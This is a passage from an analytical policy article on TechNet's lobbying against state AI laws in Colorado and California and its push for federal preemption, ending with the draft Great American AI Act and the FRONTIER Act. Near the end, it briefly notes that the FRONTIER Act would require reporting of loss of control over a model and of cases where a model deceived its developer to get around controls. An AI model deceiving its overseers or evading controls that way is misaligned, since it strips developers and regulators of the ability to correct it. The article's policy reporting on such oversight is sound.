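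Polis also had reservations, and in June he, the Attorney General and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, published a list of possible improvements. TechNet responded to each point in October in its *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024), a set of slides for the state's AI task force. It wanted narrower definitions of a high-risk system and a consequential decision, and it wanted to restore a period in which companies could correct violations. It called consumers' right to appeal against a decision "untenable in its current form" and had previously asked legislators to remove it. It also considered a delay "prudent".

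TechNet was less enthusiastic about the officials' suggestion that the law focus on developers and spare small companies that only use their software. It replied that it had questions about how the law would apply, "though not in this exact approach". The suggestion would have shifted more of the burden onto companies like TechNet's AI members.

In December 2024, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) presented a joint plan for the Colorado Technology Association and its partners, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The plan would have replaced the right of appeal with an opportunity to report concerns to the Attorney General. It would also have ended the requirement that companies report problems themselves, and allowed the Attorney General to demand documents only with reasonable cause to investigate.

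A public interest coalition of labour, civil-rights and consumer groups gave the task force the opposite advice. In its slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the coalition praised the direct notice to affected people and the broad definition of covered systems, which it said made the law harder to evade. Narrower definitions would have spared companies from assessing trivial software, but each exclusion would have left some people without notice or an appeal. The two sides disagreed over the same clauses, so better drafting alone could not have satisfied both.

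#### The delay, the lawsuit and the replacement

Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025. After a compromise collapsed during a special session in August, they postponed the law from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). The Kiowa County Press reported that Rodriguez blamed the technology industry, which he said had decided "overnight" that it preferred the 2024 law to the deal. He did not name TechNet in those remarks, and whether it played any part in the collapse is undocumented.

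On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. A magistrate judge granted a joint motion to pause enforcement, according to HR Dive (2026), and the order did not decide whether the law was constitutional. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary describes enforcement as "fully blocked", which makes the outcome sound like a court defeat for Colorado.

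Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction. Rodriguez sponsored it, and both chambers passed it by large majorities. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes its main duties. Developers must document their systems' purposes and limitations. Organisations must tell people when they use such a system to help make an important decision, and must explain its role within 30 days if the outcome is unfavourable. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

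TechNet had sought some of these changes. Until 2030, the Attorney General must give companies 60 days to correct a violation where correction is possible. The act also creates no new right for individuals to sue. TechNet did less well on appeals, because people can still ask the organisation that made the decision to reconsider it, rather than only complain to the Attorney General.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which covers the Senate committee hearing on 5 May, does not name TechNet among the speakers. TechNet's former partner, the Colorado Technology Association, supported the bill there, as did the ACLU of Colorado, which had backed the 2024 law. The privacy group EPIC was more critical, emphasising in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that legislators had repealed significant parts of the 2024 law and delayed it again.

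The 2024 act will never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed. The duties in its replacement begin on 1 January 2027, so companies did not yet have to comply with either law in early December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the January start date.

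### Children and chatbots in California

TechNet was more openly hostile to AB 1064, a 2025 California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit conversation. Senators had already narrowed the bill to meet objections, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Bauer-Kahan told Tech Policy Press that chatbots for children should be "safe by design".

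In August 2025 TechNet advertised against AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, on a page titled *The Impact of CA AB 1018*. In September it launched an advertising campaign against AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in October. Boykin thanked him in a TechNet statement, saying that the group shared the bill's goal but that the bill threatened students' access to learning tools, as well as crisis response and potentially life-saving medical treatments.

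Whether those warnings about AB 1064 were fair depends largely on how the bill defined a companion chatbot. In a letter quoted by the Daily Journal, TechNet had objected that the definition in SB 243, a separate chatbot bill that became law, still included general-purpose AI models. If AB 1064 also covered such models, "foreseeably capable" was a demanding test. A company that could not rule out a harmful conversation might have had to keep children off a general assistant that many of them used for homework. The claim about medical treatments is harder to connect to the bill's text, and Boykin did not explain it.

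The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign from the Big Tech lobby". Its chief executive, James Steyer, called the veto "deeply disappointing" in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported Tech Oversight California's estimate that fighting that year's AI bills had cost technology companies and their coalitions $2.5 million or more by the session's six-month mark. The estimate covers many organisations and bills, and the period ended before TechNet's advertisements began, so it does not show how much TechNet spent against AB 1064.

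TechNet has also opposed a follow-up to SB 243. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* lists TechNet among the opponents of the bill, which requires companies to stop their chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for users they know to be minors.

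## Why does Moore want Congress to override state AI laws, and what do opponents reply?

Moore wants Congress to set one national AI standard in place of state laws. She argues that states are producing too many AI laws that differ from one another, and that the cost of following them all will weaken American companies. In December 2025 TechNet quoted her as saying that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements".

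She had made the case at greater length a year earlier, in a letter to David Sacks, whom Donald Trump had chosen as his adviser on AI. In the letter, dated 18 December 2024 and published by TechNet (2024), she asked for "full federal preemption". She argued that companies would otherwise have to spend more on legal compliance in each state, leaving less for developing products and competing abroad. She added that constantly changing rules would make it hard to plan investments, and that small businesses would suffer most because they often lack lawyers and compliance staff.

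### Bills, laws and conflicts

The number of bills exaggerates the burden, since companies only have to comply with those that become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12 percent. That is still a lot of new laws for one year, but the total doesn't show how many place duties on AI companies or how many conflict with each other.

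Two laws strictly conflict if a company cannot obey both, but TechNet's complaint is usually milder. In its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, TechNet (2025) objected that state bills defined AI differently and required different disclosures. A company can often deal with such differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, though this costs money.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflicting requirements at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep to do so, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). But Schruers's example came from online safety, and the two main state laws on frontier models, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, are largely aligned.

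How much small businesses would benefit depends on which state laws Congress overrides. Frontier-model laws apply to few small firms, if any. A start-up is much more likely to be subject to laws on how companies use AI, for example in hiring or lending, and TechNet says that states could keep regulating harmful uses. Overriding only the frontier-model laws would therefore do little for small firms. To help them, Congress would probably have to remove some of the protections that TechNet says states could keep.

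Moore's claim about China is the least developed part of her argument. She warned Sacks that China was exporting AI models to gain a foothold in markets around the world, and that a patchwork of state laws would have a "chilling effect" on American leadership. She did not estimate how much state rules would slow an American developer. The largest developers already published much of what SB 53 later required, so that law probably did not slow them much. In her letter, she also forecast that the US AI market would reach $826 billion by 2030, but the footnote links to a Statista page on the worldwide market.

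CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

### What would the national standard require?

Moore is much more specific about the federal support she wants than about the duties she would accept. She asked Sacks for a permanent AI safety institute "or similar non-regulatory entity" to develop technical standards and focus on national security. She also wanted faster energy permits, more use of AI in government and more visas for skilled workers. She backed the CREATE AI Act, which would make it easier to enter AI research, and proposals such as the NSF AI Education Act, which would fund scholarships. None of these requests would require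 a company to test a model or report an accident.

TechNet went a little further in March 2025. It called for "narrowly tailored requirements" for frontier models, limited to models most likely to pose significant national security risks and to high-risk applications that existing rules did not cover. It did not explain what developers would have to do or who would check. Otherwise, it preferred incentives, such as tax credits and grants for companies that invest in safety research or take part in voluntary testing.

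The same comments proposed a bargain. Companies and the government would form a voluntary partnership to share information about national security threats and, "where appropriate", access. In exchange, the government would agree to federal guardrails that overrode restrictive state rules. Because the limit on states would be binding while the companies' commitments would be voluntary, supporters of state laws would have good reason to think this a poor trade unless the guardrails were strict.

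Moore gave a shorter list of requests in March 2026, when TechNet published her response to a White House framework for AI legislation. She wanted federal rules to focus on high-risk uses and national security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write scientific standards for trustworthy AI. Because NIST is not a regulator, companies would have to follow its standards only if Congress required them to, and Moore did not ask for that.

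### What became of Biden's order

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could argue that the federal government was already acting. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs and their safety tests, and his administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. These measures proved a poor substitute for a law, because Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which ended the reporting requirement.

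The institute survived and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later it still had no statute of its own, and two members of Congress proposed writing it and other existing programmes into law, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Moore had urged Sacks to make the institute permanent, so she evidently saw that it might not last, but she did not ask him to keep the reporting requirement.

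### The moratorium and the executive order

Moore publicly argues that Congress should override state AI laws and set a national standard, but she and TechNet have also supported blocking state laws before that standard exists. In its March 2025 comments, TechNet asked for a moratorium on state legislation about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted", but set no deadline for adopting them.

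In May the House of Representatives passed a much broader moratorium as part of its budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, and the bill set no federal safety standard in their place. Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, both Republicans, agreed on 29 June to cut the period to five years and exempt some kinds of law.

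In a TechNet statement, Moore applauded their agreement as a "pause on state AI model development legislation" that would give Congress the chance to pass a national framework. Her description was narrower than the provision, which also covered AI systems and automated decisions. The statement is undated but almost certainly comes from 29 or 30 June 2025, because Blackburn abandoned the deal on the 30th. The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

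Supporters of a moratorium tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Dozens of House Democrats objected in a letter that Rep. Matsui's office (2025) published on 26 November. They listed 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and 17 Republican governors among those who had opposed the earlier version. Republican leaders then left the provision out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

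Trump turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Moore called the order "an important step" but said Congress still had to act. Alan Butler, the executive director of EPIC, replied that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

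Butler was right that the order could not override a state law by itself, and Moore's call for legislation is consistent with that. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's challenge to it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state laws either.

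### The Great American AI Act

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Moore thanked the administration for its leadership and said it was "past time" for Congress to advance a law. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The politics changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks.

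On 4 June Jay Obernolte, who had spoken at TechNet's AI for America event in 2023, released a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Twice a year, these companies would have to hire a federally licensed outside auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The draft defined adequate precautions as those that ensured a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that broke the audit rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

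California requires no such audits, so the draft would have required considerably more of large developers than SB 53 does. It also went well beyond the voluntary partnership that TechNet had proposed. In return, it would have barred states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

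Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats had rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written. He did not oppose a federal law and wanted Congress to fix this one.

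Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower, stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, but only in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Like Moore, its sponsors said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

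The federal duties remained substantial. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists incidents that would have to be reported, including loss of control over a model and some cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an outside assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government, which could then consider an emergency order.

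### Would child-safety and consumer laws survive?

In a fact sheet from around the end of 2025, TechNet called it fiction that preemption would stop states from protecting children and consumers. It said "well-structured" preemption would leave states free to pass and enforce laws on child safety, privacy, discrimination and deceptive practices. The word "well-structured" makes the claim hard to disprove, because TechNet could describe any preemption law that blocked such state laws as badly structured. But TechNet cited the June 2025 budget bill as a source, and the moratorium in that bill is poor support for the claim.

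The House version of the moratorium would have let states keep enforcing general laws that treated AI like any other technology, such as those against fraud or discrimination. In most cases, it would have stopped them from enforcing civil laws written specifically for AI, such as safety rules for children's chatbots or Colorado's rules on automated decisions. The compromise that Moore applauded exempted child-safety laws and some consumer laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase companies could have fought over in court for years.

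TechNet's claim fits the 2026 proposals much better. The June draft targeted laws on developing models, and the FRONTIER Act explicitly preserves general laws, rules for organisations and people that use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules. But some consumer protections work by regulating developers. California's AB 2013, for instance, requires companies to publish information about the data they used to train generative AI, and a three-year ban on laws targeting development could well have covered it. A rule that chatbots must be safe for children might also require a company to train its model differently, and a court would then have to decide whether the exemption for minors applied.

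### The gap and the speed of the states

Opponents mainly object that preemption without a federal standard leaves people with neither state nor federal protection. The House Democrats who signed the November 2025 letter wrote that Congress should not freeze state safeguards when there were "no meaningful federal protections in place", and cited reports of suicides that chatbots had encouraged. Trahan signed that letter about six months before she released the June draft. The two positions are compatible because the draft would add new federal duties as well as limit the states.

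TechNet answers that existing laws apply whether or not someone uses AI to break them. This argument is reasonable for fraud or discrimination, though a general law may be harder to enforce when nobody outside a company knows how its system works. The argument is weak for catastrophic risk, because a ban on causing a disaster does not require a developer to look for dangerous capabilities beforehand or to tell anyone about a near miss.

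State lawmakers add that they can act sooner. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the December panel that states were "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress could learn from. He said of the proposed three-year limit, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His bill would require AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and would protect whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back.

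Moore usually replies that states "will still play a vital role", which does not address speed. Events in the two years since her letter to Sacks support Fiefia. Congress enacted no frontier-model laws in that time. California and New York both enacted such laws, and Illinois passed a frontier safety bill before the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

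The two sides are closer on how to divide the work between the federal government and the states than their language suggests. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. Stanciuc reported in *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026) that the National Governors Association wants a similar split, with states protecting consumers, workers and children. TechNet's fact sheet describes much the same arrangement. The two sides still disagree about what states should be free to do until Congress acts.

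Each side also claims public support. TechNet said a poll it commissioned with Morning Consult showed strong bipartisan backing for a single national standard, though the fact sheet omits the percentages and the questions. The House Democrats cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Both results can be true, since a voter can want a single national standard and also want strict rules. Neither poll shows whether people would support preemption without a national standard.

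### Where Congress stands

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Senators were negotiating a draft that would override them, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In the House, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, ahead of the full text, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats take control of the House in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

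Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so state laws that give more protection would survive. Butler favours building on the strongest state protections, and argues that a strong enough federal law could still serve as a common standard. He would let the ordinary legal rules settle direct conflicts between state and federal duties. Schruers told the same panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was a harmonised national approach.

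A federal minimum standard might give companies fairly consistent rules across states if Congress set it high enough that few states wanted to go further. If Congress set it low, companies would face much the same differences between state laws as before, and courts might have to decide which state laws counted as more protective. Either way, it would fall short of the "full federal preemption" that Moore requested in 2024.
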